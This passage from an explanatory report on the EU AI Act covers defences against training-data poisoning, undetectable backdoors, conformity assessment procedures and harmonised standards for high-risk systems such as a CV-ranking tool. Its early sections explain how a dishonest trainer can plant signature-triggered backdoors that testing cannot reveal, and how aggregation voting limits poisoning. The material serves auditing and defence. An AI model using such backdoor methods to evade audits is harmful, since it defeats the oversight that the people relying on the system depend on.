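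Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 to shortlist an applicant. If an attacker adds or removes nine records, the vote is at worst 26 to 24 and the applicant stays on the shortlist. A tenth could produce a tie. An altered record counts as two changes, because the attacker in effect removes the original and adds a new one, possibly in another part of the training data. The guarantee therefore covers nine added or removed records but only four altered ones.

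The guarantee also differs from one applicant to the next. Someone shortlisted by 26 votes to 24 is protected against at most one added or removed record. An auditor should ask how the margins are distributed over all applicants, because a provider could quote only the largest. The protection is small compared with the 250 documents in the 2025 study. To withstand 250 added records, the provider would need at least 500 models, nearly all voting the same way.

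The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi's experiments. The last column gives the number of added or removed images that the system provably withstands for at least half of the test images.

| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
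| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photos in ten categories | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photos in ten categories | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

For the photos, which are much harder to classify than digits, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowered accuracy by 14.5 percentage points and also reduced the protection. Judging CVs is probably more like classifying the photos than the digits.

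Voting also takes computing time. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used between 3 and 16 models and made each one smaller to reduce computation. Training all of them took less time than training one large model, but predictions took about two to eight times as long.

If the provider trusts the examples and doubts only the labels, it can use a variant by Levine and Feizi that loses much less accuracy. Each model learns from all the examples without their labels, and from the labels in its own part. With 1,000 models, the system classified 89.0% of the photos correctly and withstood 392 changed labels for half of the photos. This would suit a provider that takes CVs from a trusted archive and has outside contractors label them.

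An auditor of such a system should check that the parts are separate. If all 50 models start from the same purchased language model, a backdoor in it could influence all 50 votes, and the guarantee would not apply.

### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that testing cannot reveal every backdoor. The proof concerns a dishonest trainer, such as a company that a provider pays to train its model, and not someone who slips documents into the data. Such a trainer can give any model a backdoor that responds only to inputs with a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, so the tests give the same results as they would on a clean model.

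For some types of model, the backdoor remains undetectable even if the auditor has the model's weights and training data. In this case, the trainer uses exactly the data and training method the client prescribed and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The stronger result covers only specific training methods, so it does not show that every model could hide a backdoor this well.

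No set of tests can therefore justify the statement "this model has no backdoor". The auditor also needs evidence of who trained the model, which data and code they used, and who had access. Because a trainer can misuse random numbers, the provider should let someone else choose the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates them. If the same data, code and seed always produce the same model, an auditor can repeat the training and compare the hashes of the two models. This is realistic for a small ranking model, but few auditors could afford to retrain a large language model.

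Evidence about the process is weakest when the attacker is an insider. The ranking tool's provider assesses its own system, so an employee with enough access could plant a backdoor and alter the records. The provider can make this harder by dividing the work between several people. Before training begins, it can also give hashes of the data, code and seed to an outsider, such as an auditor working for the retail chain.

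## How does the EU AI Act assess a high-risk system, step by step?

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who checks a high-risk system before it goes on sale. For the ranking tool, the provider checks everything itself, including its paperwork and its tests for bias and data poisoning. For some other systems, a notified body examines the evidence and can refuse a certificate.

### Internal control for the ranking tool

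*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* consists of four short points, and the first only introduces the other three.

The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, which requires written policies and procedures on matters such as design, testing, data management, risk management and the reporting of serious incidents. The effort should be proportionate to the provider's size. Under the 2026 amendments, small and medium-sized companies with no partner or linked enterprises may meet some of the requirements in a simplified way, as long as this does not lower the level of protection.

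Next, the provider examines its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including a description of the tool and its development, the test results and a plan for monitoring the tool after release. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must create. The Commission must also publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to the ranking tool.

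In the third check, the provider compares the documentation with what it actually does. If, according to the documentation, two people graded every training CV without seeing the applicant's name, the provider would look for both sets of grades and would have a problem if half of the CVs had only one. It must also check that its monitoring after release matches the plan. Annex VI does not require the employee who does these checks to be independent of the developers.

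If the tool passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. In it, the provider identifies the tool, takes sole responsibility for it, confirms that it complies with the Act and lists any harmonised standards it applied. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years, according to the online guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment*.

The provider can then affix the CE mark. Since software has no casing, the mark may be digital, for example on the screen where recruiters log in. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the mark does not protect a provider from product liability. They work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name.

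Before the first sale, the provider also registers itself and the tool in an EU database. The public entry includes the tool's purpose, a short description of how it works, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Article 13 doesn't require the provider to give the instructions to anyone except deployers, but a job applicant who knows the tool's name could read them in the database. The provider keeps the technical documentation, which includes the detailed test results, and must show it to the authorities on request.

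Some providers of Annex III systems conclude that their system is not high-risk, for instance because it only sorts CVs into a searchable database. They skip the conformity assessment but still have to register the system, document their reasoning before the sale and show it to the authorities on request. Since the 2026 amendments, the public entry for these systems no longer has to summarize the reasons.

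### Assessment by a notified body

Suppose another company sells software that picks out banned fans from camera images of a stadium crowd. This is remote biometric identification, which Annex III lists under point 1. Unless the company can rely on suitable standards, it has to follow the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page:

1. The company applies to a notified body. It submits the documentation of its quality management system, a list of the AI systems that this covers and the technical documentation for each of them. It must also declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and wait for the most lenient.
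2. The notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision.
3. It examines the technical documentation of the stadium software. Where its task requires this, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary by remote connection.
4. It may demand more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's own tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
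5. It issues a certificate, or refuses one and gives detailed reasons.
6. After the sale, it audits the company periodically to make sure that the quality management system works as approved.

A notified body can get access to the model itself only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking the system and submitted a reasoned request, and trade secrets law still applies. An auditor who wanted to test a model's explanations by replacing its weights with random ones would therefore first have to show that easier tests had not settled the question. The conditions for access to data are much looser, so an auditor can more easily investigate bias in the training images or trace where they came from.

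The certificate identifies the system, summarises the assessment's conclusions and states any conditions for its validity. Under Article 44, it lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the provider can then apply for an extension based on a new assessment. If a system fails because of its training data, the notified body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

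During the periodic audits, the notified body may test certified systems again. The company must let the notified body into the premises where staff design, develop and test the systems. Annex VII does not specify how often the audits must take place.

The company can choose its notified body unless the system is for use by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. For those systems, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*.

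### Why biometric providers need standards for internal control

A provider of biometric systems may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing. *Article 43 Conformity assessment* lists four situations in which the provider must go to a notified body:

- There are no harmonised standards and no common specifications.
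- A harmonised standard exists, but the provider has not applied it or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The EU has published a harmonised standard with a restriction. The notified body is then needed only for the restricted part.

A standard gives the provider a benchmark that others wrote, and an authority can later check the product against the same benchmark. Without a standard, the stadium software's provider would have to decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for face recognition and then judge whether its own product reaches it. A notified body judges both questions independently.

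The standards must cover the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286, the European standard on quality management systems, deals with Article 17, so applying it would not allow a provider to use internal control.

The ranking tool's provider faces the same shortage of standards, but Article 43(2) still requires it to use internal control, so it cannot opt for the notified body procedure. It could hire an outside auditor, but the auditor's report would not be an Annex VII certificate.

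### Which systems take which route

| Type of system | Example | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 | Tool that ranks job applications | Internal control, with or without standards |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | Face recognition in a stadium | Notified body, or internal control if the provider fully applies suitable standards or common specifications |
| Annex I, Section A | Medical software that detects tumours in scans | Procedure under medical device law, extended to the AI Act's requirements |
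| Annex I, Section B | Robot arm with an AI safety stop | Procedure under machinery law, which is to adopt equivalent AI requirements |

Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer of the tumour software follows a single procedure, the one in medical device law, which then also covers the AI Act's technical requirements. The notified body also assesses the quality management system and has the same access to data and models as under Annex VII. Systems that fall under both Annex I and Annex III, such as medical software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, also follow the product law.

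The wording of this rule changed during the reform. Jacobs and colleagues found that under the original Act, some products could pass without anyone examining the manufacturer's quality management system. The Commission's 2025 proposal required that examination but dropped the rules on checking the technical documentation, so nobody would have had to assess the AI system itself in products that qualify through quality assurance alone. The final text requires both checks.

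The Commission has yet to decide how much of the AI Act will apply to products in Section A. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does, so that manufacturers can skip the corresponding AI Act requirements.

After machinery's move to Section B, the manufacturer of the robot arm deals almost entirely with machinery law. The Commission has to add AI requirements to that law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must cover the same subjects as the AI Act's technical requirements, plus quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. Outside assessment remains because, as Jacobs and colleagues note, machinery law already requires a third party to assess safety functions that use machine learning and change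 their own behaviour. If the robot arm's safety stop works this way, a notified body has to examine it.

### Does every Annex I system need a notified body?

Several product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Recital 20 of the 2026 amendments confirms that they keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI. Many summaries of the Act wrongly claim that a third party must assess these products. The mistake is easy to make because an AI system is high-risk under Annex I only if the product "is required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment".

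Under the toy safety directive, for example, a manufacturer of ride-on toy cars can assess them itself, without a notified body, if it applies the harmonised toy standards. If the cars have an AI system that brakes before obstacles, Article 43(3) of the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements. If these are missing or cover only some of the requirements, it needs a notified body.

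Jacobs and colleagues conclude that such a toy is high-risk, even though a manufacturer that follows the standards is not strictly "required" to use a third party, because the condition in Article 43(3) would otherwise be pointless. Recital 20 supports this reading, since it assumes that a product can contain high-risk AI even though its manufacturer may avoid outside assessment.

Other products in Annex I never need third-party assessment, so AI inside them is not high-risk by that route. Jacobs and colleagues consider custom-made medical devices a serious gap. Medical software belongs to the highest risk class if decisions based on it could kill a patient, but custom-made devices are exempt from third-party assessment unless they are implants in that class. The AI Act's requirements therefore do not apply to an AI safety component in custom-made medical software, however dangerous a failure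 would be.

Under the 2026 amendments, a product's need for outside assessment also no longer makes its AI system high-risk if the only reason for the assessment is possible radio interference that does not affect health or safety.

### How a certifier becomes a notified body

A certifier applies to the notifying authority in its own country. The authority checks the certifier's independence, competence and resources, then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. Accreditation is useful evidence for the application, but it is not enough on its own.

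Many certifiers already work under product laws, so the 2026 amendments reduce duplication by letting a certifier submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law. The authorities assess it once. This option is available only if the product law provides for such a procedure. A certifier that covers several product laws applies only once for the AI Act.

The codes in Annex XIV, which limit what each notified body may assess, fall into three groups:

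- Eleven AIP codes correspond to the product laws in Section A of Annex I. They start at 0102 because 0101 would have been machinery.
- Three AIB codes cover biometric systems: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition.
- Eight AIH codes describe the technology, such as systems that process text, or images and video.

To assess the tumour software, a notified body would need the code for medical devices (AIP 0111) and probably the one for images and video (AIH 0204). For the stadium software, it would need the image code and the one for remote identification (AIB 0201). The technology codes prevent a certifier with experience of medical scanners but not machine learning from assessing the tumour software.

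AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Most current agents run on language models, which AIH 0301 on generative AI already covers. A certifier that wants to assess agents would be wise to apply for both codes, because the boundary between them is unclear. The Commission can change the list of codes as technology develops.

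Bodies already notified under a Section A product law may assess the AI Act's requirements for now, if their notification procedure covered certain AI Act rules on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The article sets a deadline only for the application, whereas recital 18 describes the power to assess as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. A body that applied on time but is still waiting for a decision may therefore not know whether it can continue. The rules for AI in products start to apply about six months later, on 2 August 2028, so slow decisions by the authorities could leave manufacturers short of assessors at that point.

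It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated under the AI Act so far. In March 2026, two certifiers announced accreditations, rather than designations, for AI biometric systems. The Dutch accreditation council accredited the testing company DEKRA, and BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, obtained a temporary accreditation. A buyer who reads that a certifier is "accredited under the EU AI Act" should ask whether it has also been designated, and for which codes.

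Delays began with the authorities that designate assessment bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported concern that this would slow medical device approvals. The European Commission cited the late designation of assessment bodies when it proposed the 2026 reform.

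### When a system changes

A conformity assessment covers the system only as it was when assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same deployer keeps using the system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.

Providers of systems that keep learning can specify planned changes in advance. For example, the ranking tool's provider could write in its technical documentation that it will retrain the tool every month on new applications and release each version only if it passes the same accuracy and bias tests. The monthly updates would then not count as substantial modifications. Replacing the underlying language model probably would, and so would using the tool to choose which employees to dismiss, because that is a new purpose.

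In the Annex VII procedure, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider alone decides whether a change needs a new assessment, although it would have to spend time and money on one.

A deployer can also trigger the rule. If the retail chain hired a contractor to rebuild the tool around the chain's own hiring records, the chain could become the provider of the modified system and have to carry out internal control itself. The 2026 amendments specify what the original provider must then supply, including sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. A company is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.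 The exemption would protect the seller of a general chatbot if the chain ignored such an instruction and used the chatbot to rank applicants.

The exemption for older systems ends when the provider significantly changes the design. Under Recital 177 of the Act, "significant change" is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". But an older system never had a first assessment in which the provider could have planned its monthly updates, so retraining it might end the exemption, at least if the update affects compliance. A provider that wants to avoid the new rules therefore has a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even if retraining would make it more accurate or less biased.

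### Systems under the AI Office

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the 2026 amendments make the AI Office, part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of two groups. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model developed by the system's own provider or a company in the same corporate group, with exceptions for products in Annex I and for areas such as critical infrastructure and justice. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The ranking tool would fall into the first group if its provider had built it on its own general-purpose model, and into the second if it were part of a very large online professional network.

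If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for having it done before the system is sold. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies and can take it away from a body that does it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly. These assessments will mainly concern biometric systems. A ranking tool under the AI Office would still go through internal control, because Article 43 does not require a third party for it.

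### Is self-assessment enough for Annex III uses?

Jacobs and colleagues criticise internal control because no third party takes part and the provider checks its quality management system and monitoring plans only once. Annex VI does not require the periodic audits that Annex VII does. Some AI systems keep learning, and the behaviour of others is hard to predict, so a single inspection shows little about how they will perform later. The ranking tool could become more biased if it learned from its own shortlists. The provider would still have a legal duty to monitor the tool after release, but no outsider would routinely check whether it did.

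Under internal control, the provider also sets the thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether the system passes, and it has a commercial reason to be lenient. Without a harmonised standard, two providers could use very different definitions of fairness and both declare that their systems conform.

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it chose self-assessment because AI regulation was at an early stage, the sector was innovating quickly, and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. It expected thorough internal checks to work if authorities enforced the rules strictly after the sale. Recital 125 of the final Act limits third-party assessment of Annex III systems "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers' experience is in product safety and these systems pose different kinds of risk.

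The argument about expertise is still fairly strong. A certifier that knows how to test lifts may be no better than the provider at judging whether a hiring tool discriminates, and compulsory certificates from inexperienced assessors could give buyers false confidence. Legal scholars also criticise third-party assessment because certifiers are private companies hired by the providers they assess. A notified body may want to keep a client, so moving the ranking tool to Annex VII would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

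Relying on enforcement after the sale is less convincing for hiring tools than for lifts. People notice when a lift fails, but an applicant who is rejected because of her sex sees only a standard letter, so complaints will probably reveal few faulty tools. Authorities would have to look for problems themselves. Each year they could pick a few tools at random from the registration database, demand the technical documentation and repeat the most important tests, which would give every provider a reason to run those tests properly.

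Under Article 43(6), the Commission can also extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the other Annex III uses without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could, for example, require periodic outside audits for hiring tools and leave the pre-sale assessment to the provider.

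## Which European standards define the tests, and what do they leave open?

The ranking tool's provider assesses its own product, so it has to decide which tests to run and what counts as a good result. Harmonised standards should help with both. By early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC had finished only one of the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act, and that standard covers how a provider runs its organisation.

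### The standards on the list

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. JTC 21, a committee the two organisations set up in June 2021, is responsible for drafting them. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft. At the enquiry stage, national standards bodies publish a draft, collect comments and vote on it.

| Subject | Standard | AI Act | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
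| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Article 9 | Enquiry opened in May 2026 |
| Quality and governance of data | prEN 18284 | Article 10 | In preparation in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Article 10 | Opened for comment in October 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Article 12 | Enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Article 13 | In preparation in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Article 14 | Opened for comment in 2026 |
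| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 under the old numbering | Article 15 | Due to go to the Commission for review in February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Article 15 | Enquiry from 15 May to mid-July 2026 |
| Quality management system | EN 18286:2026 | Article 17 | Published in July 2026, reference in the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Article 43 | In preparation in July 2026 |

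Most of these stages come from a July 2026 list by Portail Qualité and from the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to publish. The part numbers of prEN 18229 changed between the two. In February, part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July, each of the three subjects in the old part 1 had its own part. A reference to "prEN 18229-2" is therefore ambiguous without a date.

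Other work supplements these drafts. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging, may support part of Article 12 if the Commission approves it. Another project, ISO/IEC 23282, sets out how to choose, carry out and interpret tests of systems that process language, and would suit a tool that reads CVs. JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report that explains how all the standards relate to each other.

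### EN 18286, the first finished standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The standard's reference appeared in the Official Journal three months later, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the presumption of conformity began then. The European Commission says this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the provider does not comply.

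In the October 2025 draft, CEN and CENELEC define quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. Satisfying a customer would therefore not be enough for the ranking tool's provider. The table lists the draft's main clauses, each with an invented example of what the provider might do. The final text may differ.

| Clause | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Legal requirements, scope, compliance strategy and documents | List every article that applies to the tool and decide how to meet it |
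| 5 | Management responsibility | Name the manager who can stop a release |
| 6 | Planning and quality objectives | Set a date by which every test must have a written threshold |
| 7 | Resources, competence and communication | Train the staff who grade CVs |
| 8 | Risks, design, testing, data, sustainability and product documentation | Approve each design stage before the next begins |
| 9 | Suppliers, changes, monitoring, serious incidents and faults | Decide who examines a complaint from the retail chain |
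| 10 | Review and improvement | Check each year whether the procedures worked |

The provider can add these procedures to an existing quality system. A manufacturer of medical software, for example, can add them to the system it runs under ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices. The draft also lets providers take their size into account, as long as they keep the rigour and protection that the law requires.

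An annex to the draft describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights and estimate the effects on the people concerned. The annex is "informative", meaning it gives guidance. The ranking tool's provider could follow it by discussing career breaks with trade unions and applicants before training the model.

The presumption covers much less than the standard's list of subjects might suggest. It appears to be limited to Article 17(1), on the quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires providers to draw up technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, CEN-CENELEC wrote that the standard "changes everything", but named only Article 17 as the article it mainly helps with. Annex ZA of the standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal provisions, so a buyer should read it before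 relying on a provider's claim to follow EN 18286.

For the ranking tool, EN 18286 helps only with the first check in Annex VI. Complying with it creates no presumption that the tool is unbiased, robust or secure. If an authority found that the tool ranked women lower without good reason, the provider could not defend itself by citing the standard.

### Certificates for AI management systems

Many buyers are more likely to come across ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, than EN 18286. Both cover policies, responsibilities and procedures, but the European Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 a poor match for the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a separate European standard. EN 18286 starts from a provider's legal duties, while an organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage AI for its own aims.

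The draft of EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can use it to see what it already has and what is missing, but it still has to close the gaps before it can claim to apply EN 18286.

ETUC reported that CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 to an enquiry until 12 February 2026 so that they could adopt it directly as a European standard. If they do, its name will include "EN", as EN 18286 does, and this may mislead buyers. ISO/IEC 42001 will still give no presumption of conformity, because nobody intends to harmonise it under the AI Act.

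ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The retail chain can therefore ask whether the body that issued a provider's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is accredited under ISO/IEC 42006. If so, the chain would know more about the certifier, but not about the tool.

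The draft ISO/IEC 42007 is for people who design assessment schemes. A scheme is the set of rules for one kind of assessment, such as what the assessor examines, against which requirements, and how often. The draft offers a general framework and guidance for schemes that assess AI systems themselves. It could help a group of retailers set up a common assessment for hiring tools, but the group would still have to choose the tests and pass marks. In February 2026 the international committee had approved a draft with comments, and in July the standard was still in development. (ETUC's newsletter printed its number as 42107.)

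### What the drafts leave to the provider

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but according to BSI it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The ranking tool's provider would therefore decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many. The draft is not meant for managing risks to the organisation itself, so the provider would have to consider the harm to those applicants, not just the chance that one of them sues.

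The bias draft, prEN 18283, follows the same pattern. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the procedure. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, it chooses a measure and justifies the choice. It then decides, before running any test, how large an error it will tolerate. All of this goes into a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. According to the draft, a provider cannot optimise all the measures at once.

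A provider also cannot pass just because a test found nothing, since the draft's tests presume that a system is unacceptable until the provider shows otherwise. This matters most for small samples. Suppose the provider tolerates a gap of five percentage points between the selection rates of men and women, and the whole 95% interval has to lie within this limit. If the tool shortlists 30% of each group, the test needs about 650 men and 650 women. With a tolerance of ten points, it needs about 160 of each. A more lenient tolerance therefore also requires a smaller sample, which is another reason for authorities to read the justification for it closely.

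The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing what happens in the real world. Napolitano's main example shows why that is a weakness. The campaign group Global Witness examined who saw job advertisements on Facebook and found that in France women made up 93% of the people shown one for preschool teachers and 6% of those shown one for mechanics. The advertisers had not targeted either sex. The Dutch human rights institute and the French equality regulator both found the delivery discriminatory in 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French finding and argued that its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in an advertisement.

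CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* covers only bias that is unwanted under the provider's and deployer's own specification of the system, so it leaves out deliberate discrimination. Discrimination law still applies to a company that programs its tool to reject older applicants, but an auditor who follows only the standard may not look for such a rule.

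According to Napolitano, only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. Applicants have no right to know in advance which measure of fairness a provider chose, or what gap it considers acceptable. If the Official Journal cites the standard in this form, providers will gain a presumption of conformity on bias while outsiders cannot see the choices behind it. Publishing a short version of the profile in the EU database, next to the instructions for use, would take providers little extra work because they have to write the full version anyway.

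### Missed deadlines and the fast track

The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. The committee therefore started work while the law's text could still change, and the Commission had to amend the request in 2025 to match the final version. By the end of August 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines.

At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes its two main elements:

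- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.
- If a draft did well in its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows. They would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

Committee members had grounds to object to both elements. European standards depend on consensus, and a working group that receives an almost finished text has less influence than one that writes it. Without the vote, CEN and CENELEC may also publish a standard with a fault already reported to them.

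CEN-CENELEC defended the package as temporary and as a balance between speed and inclusiveness. It stressed that the drafting group consisted of people already involved, that every draft would still go to the working groups, and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about the drafting group, but a weaker one to the complaint about comments, because people can still comment but cannot change the version that providers will use first.

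The enquiry on the draft of EN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 and produced 1,288 comments. ETUC reported that the draft failed both voting requirements, because too few national members voted for it and those that did represented too small a share of the population. JTC 21 then had to work through the comments, partly at a five-day meeting in London in March. If the draft had passed and CEN and CENELEC had skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 would not have dealt with those comments until the next edition.

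The package was supposed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but only EN 18286 was ready by early December. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal about eleven and a half months after its enquiry began. If the bias standard takes as long, its reference will appear in September or October 2027, about two months before the high-risk rules apply to the ranking tool. Two months would not be enough to collect data, run the tests and retrain a biased model, so the provider will have to base its tests on the draft or on its own judgement.

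### May private committees decide what is fair?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about the EU's institutions, opened an inquiry into the AI standards in 2025. She pointed out that the two bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how systems protect fundamental rights, according to IOI's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. An academic article, *Standardised bias?*, also discusses legitimacy and fundamental rights as limits on what standards bodies can do under the Act.

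A committee of engineers can measure how much weight a lift cable holds before it breaks, but no measurement can settle how large a disadvantage for women is acceptable in a ranking. Elected legislators usually make such decisions, and people who disagree can vote them out or challenge the law in court.

The main argument for the committees is their expertise. Legislators cannot write test methods for every type of AI system and would struggle to keep them up to date. Standards also remain subordinate to the law, at least on paper, because they have no legal effect until the Commission has checked them against the Act. Providers also do not have to follow them.

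The current drafts set no limits on how much bias is acceptable. The committee thus largely avoids the accusation that it is overstepping its role, but each provider must then decide the limit for its own product. For hiring tools, it would be better for the committee to define the test method and a public authority to set the minimum threshold.

### Who takes part

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Organisations that represent workers, consumers or small companies can also join discussions and comment on drafts, but only the national members vote.

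Participating in standardisation is expensive for a small organisation. At a CEN and CENELEC event in January 2026, the trade union confederation said that only "professional" standardisers could afford to participate, according to slides published by CEN-CENELEC (2026). To influence the vote, the confederation would need to persuade national members, and it does not have 34 experts to send to them. It has a formal right to give an opinion on a standard, but the slides describe this right as "nice to have" with "limited teeth".

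CEN-CENELEC replies that JTC 21 has brought together the widest range of participants ever involved in European AI standards, and has a special group to improve inclusiveness. That group surveyed the committee in spring 2025, and 146 of 195 eligible participants responded. The Commission also funds participation, and reports that one programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts, though for digital standards in general, not only AI. These efforts may bring in more people, but participation figures do not show whose proposals end up in the standards.

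### Paying to read the rules

Standards organisations finance part of their work by selling standards. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft prEN 18228, costs from €173.40. Ten documents at that price would cost more than €1,700, a minor expense for the software company, but a rejected applicant who wants to know how the provider should have tested the tool may be unwilling to pay it. Some drafts are easier to obtain. BSI, for example, invites people to read and comment on drafts online during the comment period.

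EU courts have begun to treat harmonised standards more like law. In the 2016 James Elliott case, the Court of Justice held that they form part of EU law. In March 2024, in a case brought by the campaign groups Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, it ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. A later decision by the European Commission (2024) confirms that people may request harmonised standards under the EU's rules on access to documents, though this is still more trouble than opening a law on a public website.

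### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

The dispute about openness also covers how the standards are written. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudswoman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also asked for rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

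In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting. It issues the request, receives a report every six months on progress and participation, and decides whether the finished standard is good enough. Seven officials follow the work of JTC 21 as observers without a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, and the Commission plans to use its own staff instead of outside consultants for the final reviews. Even after a reference to the standard is published in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

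The Commission considers the technical content of standards to be the responsibility of the standards organisations. It described standardisation as private, market-driven and based on consensus. But choosing between two measures of bias is a decision about rights as well as a technical one.

In the correspondence, Corporate Europe Observatory also asked which organisations the experts worked for, and the Commission answered that it held no documents showing this. Commission officials can learn much by attending the meetings, and the six-monthly reports must describe how CEN and CENELEC enabled different groups to participate. But without a list of employers, neither the Commission nor anyone else can easily check whether a few companies dominate.

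The Ombudswoman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case file for the reply by the European Commission (2026). But two days later she asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

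### Common specifications and the reform of the system

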